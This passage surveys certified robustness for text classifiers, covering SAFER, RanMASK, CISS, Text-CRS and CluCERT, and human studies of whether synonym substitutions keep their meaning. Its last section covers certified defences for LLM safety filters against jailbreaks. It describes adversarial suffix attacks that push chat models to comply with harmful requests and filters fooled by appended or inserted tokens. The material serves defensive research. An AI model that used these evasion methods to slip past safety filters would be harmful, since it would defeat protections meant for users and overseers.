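Here q_i is the smallest overlap between the random set of word i and the random set of any permitted substitute. The leading label's probability can fall by at most the limit, and a rival's can rise by at most the same amount, so the answer is safe if the gap between them is more than twice the limit.

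The argument assumes nothing about layers, attention or subword pieces. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proved the limit for word substitutions. It also proved that no tighter limit follows from the vote shares alone, because some classifier with the same shares on the original text would let the attacker reach the limit exactly.

### SAFER

The limit is strict for long texts. If 50 words have an overlap of 0.99 each, the product is 0.605, so a label's share of the vote can change by up to 0.395. With two labels, the winner then needs almost 90% of the vote. With 100 such words, the share can change by up to 0.634, and even a unanimous vote cannot guarantee the prediction. Most words in a long text therefore need the same random set as their substitutes.

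Ye and colleagues build such sets by following chains of synonyms. If the chains from a word reach at most K words, its random set contains all of them. These words then share the same set, so their overlap is 1 and swapping one for another leaves the vote unchanged. This resembles the connected-component clusters of robust encodings, except that each word is replaced with a random member of its cluster instead of a fixed one. If the chains reach more than K words, the random set contains only the K nearest, and the overlap can fall below 1.

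A larger K increases the overlap but mixes in less similar words. The table gives percentages for a CNN on IMDB when the attacker may replace every word.

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 |
| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 |
| 1,000 | 67.54 | 65.13 |

Nobody can run the classifier on every possible copy, so the program estimates the shares from a sample. For n copies and a permitted error probability δ, it subtracts a safety margin from the observed gap between the two leading labels:

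safety margin = 2 × √[ (ln(1/δ) + ln(number of labels)) / 2n ]

SAFER uses 5,000 copies and an error probability of 1%, which makes the margin about 0.046 for two labels. Using four times as many copies would halve the margin.

The classifier used in the vote needs no special loss. Ye and colleagues trained it with data augmentation, altering the training texts at random with the same sets used in the vote. For BERT, they adjusted only the top layer. The vote with BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35% on IMDB, while the attack by Jin and colleagues reduced an ordinary BERT's accuracy from 91% to 20.1%. To the knowledge of Ye and colleagues, theirs was the first practically useful certified accuracy for a model as large as BERT.

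With a CNN on IMDB, SAFER's 81.16% was only 1.4 points above IBP training in the same experiment. The test used 1,250 reviews, so the gap could be chance. Smoothing's main advantage on IMDB was that it could use BERT. On Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, SAFER raised certified accuracy from 14.00% to 24.92%, a clearer gain, though the accuracy was still low.

The result also depends heavily on the synonym lists. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports that SAFER with BERT certified only 69.20% of IMDB reviews in a second test, which used the lists of Jia and colleagues. Chains of synonyms in those lists lead from "good" to "bad", so SAFER must either draw from a very large set or accept a smaller overlap.

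### Hiding words instead of replacing them

SAFER assumes that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) consider this assumption unrealistic. Their method, RanMASK, hides most of the words in each copy of the text behind a mask symbol and trains the classifier on such texts. If a copy hides every word the attacker changed, it is identical to the copy of the original text with the same positions hidden, whatever words the attacker used.

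Suppose each copy keeps 10 of a text's 100 words and the attacker changes 2. The probability that a copy contains at least one changed word is:

1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99) ≈ 0.191

At most 19.1% of the votes can change. If the sample proves that the leading label has more than 69.1% of the vote, it keeps a majority after any two changes. For n words, s of them kept and d changed, the general form is:

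greatest change in a share = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s positions out of n. In the example, six changes require a vote share above 97.8%, and with seven even a unanimous vote isn't enough. Keeping only five words would raise the maximum to twelve changes, but the classifier would have to recognise the label from them alone.

SAFER's guarantee covers replacing words at every position, but only with listed synonyms, while RanMASK's allows any replacement word but only at a few positions. Neither perturbation set contains the other, so certified accuracy can't be used to rank the two methods. RanMASK's guarantee also covers replacing "good" with "bad", which perhaps ought to change the answer.

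Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of the texts in AG News against any change of five words, and more than half of those in SST-2 against any change of two. *MaskPure* (2024) lists RanMASK's results on AG News by masking rate. Masking 90% of the words gave an accuracy of 91.1% and a median certificate of five words, while masking 80% gave 92.0% and three words.

The same table lists a median of one word for RanMASK when it hides 40% of the words, which the argument above can't support. Each copy keeps 60% of the words, so a single changed word appears in 60% of the copies, and the correct label is guaranteed at most 40% of the vote. The two-word entries at masking rates of 60% and 70% are also higher than a unanimous vote could prove.

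Some masking certificates also use a tighter limit on how much of the vote the correct label can lose. The attacker gains only from copies that contain a changed word and that the classifier had labelled correctly. If β is the share of copies with a changed word that had been labelled correctly, the correct label can lose at most β × 0.191 in the example. This limit is valid for the true β, but β depends on which words the attacker picks. *MaskPure* replaces β with the label's overall share of the vote, an approximation it describes as informed by RanMASK.

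Suppose that share is 0.65. The approximation leaves 0.65 − 0.65 × 0.191 ≈ 0.526, still a majority. But if the attacker picks the two words the classifier relies on most, every copy containing them may have been classified correctly, and the share can fall to 0.65 − 0.191 = 0.459. Attackers look for such words, so a radius computed this way is estimated rather than proven.

Accuracy under attack can also overstate the robustness of smoothed models. *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) tested a model trained on randomly masked texts and found that attacks succeeded least when the model used a single randomly masked copy of the input, and more often when it averaged over more copies. The paper concludes that much of the apparent robustness came from confusing the attack's search, because one copy gives a noisier signal than an average.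 Certificates involve no search, so this problem doesn't affect them.

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) finds that RanMASK loses more clean accuracy than the other defences compared, and that hiding 30% of the words instead of 90% recovers some of that accuracy. But at 30%, the masking argument can't certify robustness to even one changed word. *RobustMask* (2025) applies the same masking idea to models that rank texts.

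### CISS: noise inside the model

CISS, the method from the causal-intervention paper, adds noise to a numerical representation of the text instead of to the words. A small convolutional encoder turns the text x into the representation s(x). CISS then adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every number in s(x), and another network ending in BERT classifies the result. The paper presents this as a way to remove the influence of writing style, but the proof doesn't depend on that interpretation.

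For normal noise there is a standard result from work on images. If the leading label's share of the vote is at least p, the vote stays the same for every representation within a Euclidean distance R:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. A share of 0.90 gives R = 1.28σ, and a share of 0.99 gives 2.33σ.

By itself this certifies only a ball of representations. CISS uses IBP to extend the certificate to texts. It draws the usual boxes around the permitted words, passes them through the encoder, and computes the distance from s(x) to the farthest corner of the final box. If this distance is at most R, the representation of every text in B(x) lies inside the certified ball, so the certificate covers the text under any number of substitutions from the list.

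IBP only has to pass through the shallow encoder, and sampling handles BERT, so the depth that made interval bounds fail is no longer a problem. Training minimises the ordinary loss on noisy representations plus a penalty that applies whenever the box comes too close to the edge of the ball or extends beyond it. The encoder can shrink or stretch its representations to suit the noise. Values of σ from 0.5 to 4 gave certified accuracies between 90.14% and 90.47% on Yelp.

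The table compares certified accuracies, in percent, with the lists of Jia and colleagues and no limit on the number of changes.

| Method | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| IBP with a CNN | 83.81 | 68.60 |
| SAFER with BERT | 80.63 | 69.20 |
| CISS with BERT | 90.58 | 76.45 |

Under Dong and colleagues' convex-hull attack, CISS kept an accuracy of 91.72% on Yelp and 78.29% on IMDB, so its robust accuracy is within about two points of the certified figures. SAFER's accuracy under the same attack equals its certified accuracy to the second decimal place on both datasets. This would mean the attack succeeded on every text without a certificate, which is surprising enough that both SAFER results need checking.

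CISS still certified fewer IMDB reviews than the larger CNN with EIBC word vectors and IBP training, which needs no sampling. CISS can use BERT, but this is less of an advantage when BERT's input comes through a small encoder that must itself satisfy interval bounds.

### Text-CRS: reordering, insertion and deletion

All these certificates assume that the attacker leaves the number and order of the words alone. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, give each kind of edit its own noise:

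- For substitutions, the program draws close synonyms more often than distant ones.
- For reordering, it shuffles words at random within groups.
- For insertions, it shuffles the whole text and adds normal noise to the word vectors.
- For deletions, it shuffles the whole text and blanks out each word with a fixed probability.

If the program shuffles all the words of a text uniformly at random, every reordering of the text gives the same distribution of random copies, so reordering can't change the vote shares. An insertion or deletion moves all the later words, but shuffling cancels that effect too, so the other noise has to account only for the words that were added or removed.

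Zhang and colleagues tested an LSTM and BERT on 500 texts from each of three datasets, with 100,000 copies per text and an error probability of 0.1%. These are the certified accuracies for BERT on IMDB, in percent.

| Noise | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 89.6 | 92.2 | 90.8 | 91.4 |
| Medium | 83.6 | 92.4 | 88.4 | 90.2 |
| High | 78.8 | 91.8 | 84.0 | 89.2 |

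An ordinary BERT had a clean accuracy of 91.52%. The reordering column suggests that the sentiment of a long review depends little on word order, at least for a model trained on shuffled reviews.

The substitution column looks better than SAFER's 87.35%, but the results don't state how large a change each figure covers. Text-CRS measures substitutions in steps. Replacing a word with its closest synonym counts as one step, and with its fourth closest as four. With two labels, the certified number of steps comes to:

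−ln(2(1 − p))/ε

At low noise ε is 0.1, and at high noise it is 0.02. Even if all 100,000 copies agreed, the certificate would cover about 89 steps at low noise and 444 at high noise. The average IMDB review has 215 words, so an attacker who replaces half of them with their closest synonyms exceeds what low noise can certify. By contrast, SAFER's figure of 87.35% covers changes to every word that has a synonym.

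Zhang and colleagues also state that Text-CRS beats SAFER and CISS on substitutions in every setting, but their results contain two exceptions. SAFER was 0.2 points better for the LSTM on Amazon reviews at low noise, and CISS was 5.2 points better for BERT on IMDB at high noise.

### Language models as classifiers

Chat models can classify text when prompted, but many are available only as paid services that return answers without giving access to the weights. IBP and linear relaxation need the weights, so they can't be used on these models. Randomised smoothing needs only the answers, which it combines by vote. However, users can't normally train these models to read texts made mostly of mask symbols.

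In 2024, Ji and colleagues proposed a remedy called self-denoising, in which the language model first fills in the masked words and then classifies the completed text. The masking proof still holds because the model fills the gaps using only the masked copy, so filling and classifying together count as one classifier. But each masked copy now needs two runs of the model.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, try to reduce the computation this takes and to increase the radius, here the number of words that may change. A language model first cuts the text down to its most important words. The program then makes copies of the shortened text, hiding some words in each and filling the gaps, without further queries, with synonyms from a dictionary and from nearby word vectors. It groups the copies by meaning, keeps only the largest group, and takes a vote within it.

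The experiments used ChatGPT-3.5, with 1,000 copies of each text, 2,000 texts per dataset and an error probability of 5%. GSM8K is a collection of mathematical word problems that the model answers with a number. The table gives the average certified radius, measured in words.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoising | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
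| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

All four rows use the shortened texts. In a separate test with Vicuna, an open language model, CluCERT had a clean accuracy of 91.0% on SST-2 and 84.3% on AG News. TextBugger, an attack that makes small changes to words, still succeeded on 41.3% and 29.8% of the texts. CluCERT prepared 1,000 copies in about a seventh of the time self-denoising took.

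These radii may not be guarantees. They apply to the shortened text, but an attacker changes the full text, where one changed word could alter which words the language model keeps. Wang and colleagues also use the same approximation as *MaskPure*, replacing the factor in the limit with the label's share of the vote. They acknowledge that this assumes the classifier's answer is independent of whether a changed word is present.

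CluCERT's proof may also fail because of how the program fills the gaps. The proof assumes that two texts yield the same copy whenever all the changed words are hidden. This is true if the program sees only the masked text when it fills the gaps. But the description suggests that it fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word. If so, when an attacker replaces "good" with "awful", the copies that hide "awful" contain synonyms of it. The changed word then still affects those copies, and the limit no longer follows.

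Discarding copies also causes difficulties, because the masking formula gives the probability of a changed word among all copies, and the proportion in the largest group may differ. Wang and colleagues prove that grouping increases the radius, but they assume that it raises the leading label's share and lowers the others'.

A larger radius isn't clearly better on GSM8K. A certificate that covers changes to any one word also covers changing "three" to "five", which usually changes the correct answer. A model that gave the same answer after such a change would meet the definition of robustness but would usually be wrong on the changed problem.

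### The price of a vote

IBP takes about two runs of the model per certificate, while SAFER takes 5,000, CISS about 30,000 and Text-CRS about 100,000. That is practical for a small classifier on a graphics processor, but even CluCERT's 1,000 copies of each of 2,000 texts require two million paid queries per dataset.

Fewer copies are often enough. CISS certified 75.25% of IMDB reviews with 300 copies and an error probability of 5%, and 76.45% with 30,000 copies and an error probability of 0.1%. Large samples matter more when the certificate needs very close to 100% of copies to get the same label, as it does for long texts or many changes.

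Sampling also means that a certificate can be false. In SAFER's test, each text that doesn't qualify for a certificate has at most a 1% chance of receiving one. Among 1,250 reviews, the expected number of false certificates is therefore at most about a dozen, and probably far lower, since only borderline texts have a chance close to 1%. IBP and the exact counts from encodings don't have this risk.

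The certificate applies to the ideal vote over all possible copies, but a deployed program samples only a limited number of them. Suppose the certificate proves that the correct label keeps at least 52% of the ideal vote on every permitted text. If the share is that low on the attacker's text, a vote among 101 copies gives the wrong answer about a third of the time, and an attacker who is allowed to resubmit the text can try again. With 5,001 copies, the error rate falls to about 0.2%. A defender who wants the full benefit of the certificate therefore has to run a large vote on every text, even when no one is attacking.

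Smoothing lowers clean accuracy because the classifier works from copies of the text with words replaced or masked. SAFER's CNN lost little at K = 100, but in one comparison using the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82%. With masking, hiding a larger share of the words increases the certified radius but lowers clean accuracy further.

Smoothing leaves the original classifier as vulnerable as before, so a company that certifies the vote but serves single answers from that classifier, to save time or money, gives its users no guarantee.

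## Do the permitted substitutions preserve meaning?

A model should give the same answer for every text in B(x) only if the words in the substitution sets preserve the correct label. If a substitution changes the label, a model certified to give the same answer throughout B(x) must be wrong on at least one text. The sets may also leave out words that readers would accept as substitutes. An attacker can use those words, and the certificate doesn't cover the resulting texts.

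### Where the lists come from

Many substitution lists consist of a word's nearest neighbours among counter-fitted vectors. This excludes most antonyms, but two words can have nearby vectors without being interchangeable. In reviews quoted by Jia and colleagues, the genetic search changed "marred" to "tempered", "badly written" to "desperately written" and "worst writing" to "toughest writing".

All these substitutes had passed the language-model filter, which rejects a substitute only if it lowers the logarithm of the passage's probability by more than 5. With natural logarithms, the altered passage can be about 150 times less probable than the original. The filter also measures how probable a passage is, not what it means, so it may allow "the film was good" to become "the film was bad".

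The PWWS search takes its substitutes from WordNet, a lexical database that groups synonyms by sense, but ignores which sense a word has in the sentence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion, and its only synonym in that sense is "commend". PWWS also allows "urge" and "advocate", which are synonyms of "recommend" when it means to push for something.

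Huang and colleagues applied a part-of-speech rule to their paraphrase database, PPDB. The rule still allowed "fails loudly" to become "fails aloud", which a reader would understand but hardly anyone would write.

Each source also omits acceptable words. Nearly half of the vocabulary used by Jia and colleagues has no substitutes, and the limit of eight neighbours can exclude other suitable words. A general list of synonyms misses words that are interchangeable only in a particular sentence. For example, a director may have "made" or "delivered" a fine film, although the two verbs usually mean different things. *Lexical Substitution is not Synonym Substitution* (2025) therefore argues that a program should choose substitutes that fit the whole sentence.

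### Checking the lists against WordNet

Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 news articles. Only 20.2% of the substitutes were synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% belonged to a different sense of the original word. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word, such as a verb in a different tense.

They also looked at the 30 nearest counter-fitted neighbours of each word that TextFooler had replaced. On average, these included 0.22 synonyms in the right sense, 1.01 in a wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 or so had none of these relations to the original in WordNet.

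These figures probably make the lists look worse than they are. A program chose each word's sense, and it can make mistakes. Chiang and Lee did not ask readers to judge the 27 unrelated words, some of which may work in context. Lists for certificates are also shorter, and the nearest eight neighbours should be better substitutes than the nearest 30.

Chiang and Lee's results on automatic filters are harder to dismiss. Many attacks use a sentence encoder, a model that turns a passage into a vector, and reject an altered text if its vector is too different from the original's. Similarity thresholds are often around 0.85 or lower. Replacing words with random common words still left the average similarity at roughly 0.80 or more, and antonyms scored about as high as synonyms. A grammar checker did little better. It reported an average of 0.97 errors in sentences where the researchers had put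 an average of 4.37 verbs into the wrong form.

### Tests with readers

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked online workers whether successful attacks preserved the meaning of the original texts. The workers saw each original beside its altered version and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5 where 4 meant "agree". Ten people rated each pair, with 100 pairs for each combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70.

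The wording of the question affects the ratings. Morris and colleagues warn that people asked to rate "similarity" give high scores to any two texts that share most of their words, which may explain the better results in earlier studies. On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the same answer, so the judgements are also noisy.

Other workers rated word pairs without seeing them in a sentence. On average, they agreed that a replacement preserves meaning only when the two counter-fitted vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 or more (vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1). Jia and colleagues based their lists on the genetic attack, which accepts a similarity of 0.75, so the certified sets probably contain many pairs that these raters would reject. However, the genetic attack could replace the same word repeatedly, which Jia and colleagues forbid,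 so its average of 2.70 may understate how well their substitutions preserve meaning.

For classification, a substitution only has to preserve the correct label, not the whole meaning. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested this with 378 participants and successful attacks from nine methods. The participants read original and altered reviews of up to 50 words and labelled each one positive or negative. They also compared altered reviews with their originals and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning was preserved. The table shows six of the nine attacks. FGA is Jia and colleagues' version of the genetic search. BAE and CLARE use a masked language model, such as BERT, to generate candidate words for a gap.

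| Attack | Source of substitutes | Correctly labelled (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted vectors | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| FGA | Counter-fitted vectors | 84.2 | 2.67 |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| BAE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| CLARE | Masked language model | 55.4 | 1.7 |
| Unaltered reviews | – | 88.8 | – |

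Across all nine attacks, participants gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered reviews. They also mislabelled 11% of the unaltered ones, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the error rate. For FGA and TextFooler, the difference from unaltered reviews was not statistically significant. This result favours certificates based on counter-fitted vectors, but FGA could change at most 20% of the words, and many certificates allow all of them to change.

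People don't necessarily preserve meaning better than programs when they replace words. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that over 80% of successful algorithmic attacks kept the original sentiment, compared with 58% of those written by people.

In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human judges found that only 7% of one team's altered fact-checking texts preserved the meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The attack used a masked language model and could also remove words, so the figures are weak evidence about synonym lists. Some researchers still rely on automatic checks alone. *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla classifiers, used a similarity threshold and left validation by human readers for future work.

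### Acceptable one at a time

Suppose a review reads "A modest, gentle and unhurried comedy", and the attacker may replace "modest" with "slight", "gentle" with "mild" and "unhurried" with "slow". In the invented ratings below, a number above zero means that readers take the review as positive, and each replacement lowers the rating by 0.8.

| Text | Replacements | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| A modest, gentle and unhurried comedy | 0 | 2.0 |
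| A slight, gentle and unhurried comedy | 1 | 1.2 |
| A modest, mild and unhurried comedy | 1 | 1.2 |
| A modest, gentle and slow comedy | 1 | 1.2 |
| A slight, mild and unhurried comedy | 2 | 0.4 |
| A slight, mild and slow comedy | 3 | −0.4 |

The review still sounds friendly after any one replacement, because the other two adjectives remain, but with all three replaced it sounds like a complaint. B(x) includes that last version because the attacker chooses the word at each position independently. The language-model filter can't exclude it, since it scores each substitute next to the original words and never checks two replacements together.

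Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, estimated how often a whole attack preserves meaning. Online workers rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that individual replacements kept the same meaning in context. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements and 13% of PWWS's scored above 5 ("somewhat agree"). An attack usually changes several words, so Hauser and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each replacement preserves meaning. They concluded that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks, depending on the method, don't preserve meaning.

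The multiplication assumes that replacements are independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. It also counts an attack as invalid if a single replacement fails, even when the sentiment is still obvious, so their conclusion is compatible with readers labelling 85.9% of TextFooler's reviews correctly. By the same calculation, even if readers would accept 90% of the substitutes on a list, a text with 20 replacements has only a 12% chance of containing no bad ones.

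Evidence is mixed on whether labels also become less reliable. In *Double Perturbation* (2021), readers gave the same sentiment before and after a synonym substitution for 85% of original texts, but for only 71% of texts that a search had already altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of changed words affected how much meaning survived but not how often readers chose the correct label. Their texts had at most 40% of the words changed, so the result may not hold when an attacker changes nearly all of them.

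### When robustness requires a mistake

Suppose a real reviewer writes "A slight, mild and slow comedy" and means it as criticism. This text is in the perturbation set of the positive review above. A model that is robust on the positive review must classify it as positive, so it gets the negative review wrong. If the perturbation sets of two reviews with opposite labels share even one text, no model can be robust on both.

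Certified training optimizes for all these requirements at once, so contradictions between them may cause some of its loss in clean accuracy. This may be why Jia and colleagues suggest that the substitutions act as noise.

The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that contradictions aren't the main cause of the lost clean accuracy, at least for small sets. In their word-level experiment, adversarial training on the same substitutions came close to IBP training's robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy, which suggests that the loss comes mainly from IBP's loose bounds. Contradictions could matter more on IMDB, where the attacker may change every word of a long review. Removing the substitutes that readers reject and retraining would show whether clean accuracy recovers, but none of these studies did this.

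### Does a larger set do any harm?

A defender can reply that unnecessary words only make a guarantee stronger. Let V(x) be the set of altered texts that attackers might use and that readers would label like the original. If B(x) contains all of V(x), a certificate for B(x) also covers every valid attack:

certified accuracy on B ≤ robust accuracy on B ≤ robust accuracy on V

The logic is sound, but it requires the lists to include every acceptable word, and they omit some. The certificate therefore covers only the valid attacks inside B(x).

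The inequality also doesn't show how much the certificate underestimates robustness on V(x). Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings for preserved meaning rose to about 4 out of 5, while the attack's success rate against an undefended BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. Hauser and colleagues object that these thresholds also exclude many replacements that their raters accepted, so BERT's real vulnerability lies between these figures.

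If BERT starts from the 90.9% accuracy that Jin and colleagues measured on IMDB, an attack that succeeds 13.9% of the time leaves it correct on about 78% of reviews. The CNN that Jia and colleagues trained for certified robustness had a clean accuracy of 81% and a certified accuracy of 74.2% on their looser set of substitutions. The CNN's 74.2% is proved, while BERT's 78% is only an upper limit on its accuracy under attack, because it comes from one search. But a defender who cares only about close synonyms may be giving up a lot of clean accuracy to resist attacks that no reader would consider valid.

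Better lists could reduce that drawback. Chiang and Lee recommend using only synonyms that match the word's sense in the sentence. A certificate can adopt this rule because the program can determine the sense from the original text before it fixes S(x,i). Rules about the whole altered text are harder to adopt. A sentence-similarity threshold may allow either of two replacements but not both, and separate lists for each position can't represent that restriction. Limiting the number of replacements is a simpler way to prevent small changes from adding up.

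### Changes that no word list covers

Word-for-word sets keep the number and order of words fixed. They therefore exclude many harmless edits:

- An attacker can insert "honestly" at the start of a review.
- Deleting "really" from "really boring" leaves the sentiment unchanged.
- "Dull and slow" can become "slow and dull".
- "The film put me to sleep" can become "I fell asleep during the film".

Huang and colleagues exclude paraphrases from their specification, and Jia and colleagues leave insertions and deletions to future work. Some later certificates do cover insertions, deletions and reordering, but these edits can reverse the meaning of a text. A guarantee against deleting any one word also covers deleting "not" from "not good", and a guarantee against any reordering means the model makes the same prediction for "good, not bad" and "bad, not good".

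Paraphrases are harder still, because one phrase can replace another of a different length and structure. A program therefore can't list the alternatives position by position. Morris and colleagues left open how well BERT would withstand paraphrases that preserve meaning and grammar.

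## Guarantees for large language models, 2023–2026

Large language models mostly write text, so a proof has no single correct output to preserve. For example, two explanations of photosynthesis can differ in every sentence and both be correct. Researchers therefore try to guarantee some property of the output. Much of this work concerns refusal. Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, and a prompt that gets around this training is called a jailbreak.

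The attacker also has more freedom than in the earlier experiments. The attacker writes the whole prompt and only wants an answer, so none of it has to look natural. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack that appended 20 gibberish tokens (words or pieces of words) to harmful requests and made GPT-3.5 comply up to 84% of the time. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^94 suffixes of that length, and the tokens don't have to come from a synonym list. Prompts can also be very long, and many companies keep their models' weights private.

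### Certifying a filter instead of the generator

Kumar and colleagues certify not the generator but a filter that labels each prompt harmful or safe before it reaches the generator. This turns the problem back into classification, and it works even if the generator's weights are private.

An ordinary filter is easy to attack. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and it flagged all 120 harmful test prompts. When an attack appended 12 tokens chosen to mislead the filter, it flagged none of them. Their procedure, erase-and-check, protects the filter by running it several times. Against suffixes of up to d tokens, it works as follows:

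1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, repeating this until d tokens are gone.
3. Reject the prompt if the filter flagged any of these d + 1 texts.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful request P, and an attacker appends a suffix of at most d tokens. At some point the program has erased exactly that suffix, so the filter reads P itself and flags it. The attacked prompt thus inherits the filter's verdict on the original, whatever the suffix contains and however the filter works:

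share of attacked prompts rejected ≥ share of original harmful prompts the filter flags

One can therefore compute the certified accuracy by running the filter on unaltered harmful prompts, without any attack. It was 100% for DistilBERT on the 120 test prompts. Kumar and colleagues also used Llama 2, an open language model, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". Its certified accuracy was 92% on all 520 requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

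A majority vote over the shortened texts, as in randomised smoothing, could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens. Erase-and-check can certify longer suffixes because it rejects a prompt if even one shortened text is flagged as harmful, but this protects only against harmful prompts passing as safe. Kumar and colleagues argue that no user would try to get a harmless prompt rejected. That is less clear when a prompt includes web pages or documents by other people, who might want the model to refuse.

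The certified accuracy doesn't depend on d, and a filter that flagged every prompt would score 100%, so the figure means little without the accuracy on safe prompts. For suffixes of up to 30 tokens, this was at least 97% with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. But the test was easy, because ChatGPT had written safe prompts about things like the life and contributions of Marie Curie, while the AdvBench requests are openly harmful. Less clear-cut requests would probably cause more mistakes.

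The guarantee makes some false alarms unavoidable. For example, AdvBench includes the request "Write a step-by-step guide for making a homemade bomb". If the filter flags it, erase-and-check must also reject the same sentence with "shelter" added at the end, because that is the harmful request plus a short suffix. A better filter can't avoid this false alarm without giving up the certificate for the original request.

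### The cost of erasing tokens elsewhere

If the attacker can insert a block of tokens anywhere, the program has to try erasing every block of up to d tokens. If the added tokens can be scattered, it has to try erasing every set of up to d tokens. The table gives the number of texts to check when d = 20 and the prompt, as received, is 100 tokens long.

| Added tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| A suffix | 21 |
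| One block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Two blocks anywhere, up to 20 tokens each | about 1.3 million |
| Scattered tokens | about 7 × 10^20 |

More checks mean more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged one shortened text in 1,000, with each mistake independent of the others, erase-and-check would reject about 2% of safe prompts in the suffix case and 84% in the single-block case. Real mistakes aren't independent, but accuracy with Llama 2 fell faster for inserted blocks than for suffixes. To prevent such mistakes, Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. With this filter, erase-and-check accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when erasing blocks of up to 30 tokens.

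With DistilBERT, checking for one inserted block took about 0.3 seconds per prompt. This time hardly changed as d rose from 10 to 30, probably because the safe prompts averaged only 14 tokens, so most had few longer blocks to erase. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds at d = 2, 4.59 at d = 4 and 28.11 at d = 6, even on these short prompts. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scattered its tokens, so a defender might accept the weaker guarantee for blocks.

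In the suffix case, checking only a random 30% of the shortened texts detected more than 90% of the attacked prompts in under 0.03 seconds each. This faster check has no guarantee, because it may skip the one text in which exactly the attack has been removed.

Erase-and-check does not cover word substitutions. If an attacker replaces a word in the harmful request with a synonym, erasing cannot restore the original, so the filter has to recognise the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work.

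### Worst-case bounds under smoothing

Randomised smoothing can guarantee robustness to replaced tokens, and already does so for language models used as classifiers, as in the CluCERT experiments by Wang and colleagues. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to safety detectors, which are language models instructed to judge whether a prompt is harmful. In one version, the program makes many copies of the prompt, masks each token in them with probability β, and averages the detector's scores, where 1 means harmful and 0 means safe. It rejects the prompt if the average is at least a threshold τ.

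If an attacker replaces d tokens, a random copy hides all of them with probability β^d. Those copies are equally likely for the original and the altered prompt, so:

average on the altered prompt ≥ average on the original − (1 − β^d)

Suppose β is 0.1 and the detector flags every copy of the original. The guaranteed average is then 0.1 after one replacement, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. A majority vote, with τ = 0.5, would certify nothing. Chen and colleagues set τ to 0.000046, so the program rejects a prompt even if the detector flags only about one copy in 22,000. When they raised τ to 0.1 in six of their test configurations, the average certified radius fell to zero.

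The table shows the average number of replacements they could certify for 50 AdvBench requests with β = 0.1. They used a million copies per request and a confidence level of 99%. Besides masking tokens, they tried replacing tokens with random ones and, as in the 2023 defence SmoothLLM, replacing characters with random ones.

| Noise | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | GPT-4o | Estimated limit |
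|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked tokens | 1.00 | 1.92 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Random tokens | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.54 | 2.02 | 2.12 |
| Random characters | 2.25 | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.84 | 4.04 |

The last row counts characters, so its figures aren't comparable with the others. The last column gives an estimate of the largest sensible radius. For each request, Chen and colleagues marked the fewest tokens whose removal would take away the harmful meaning, then subtracted one from their number. If three tokens carry the meaning, replacing all three can produce a harmless request, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong.

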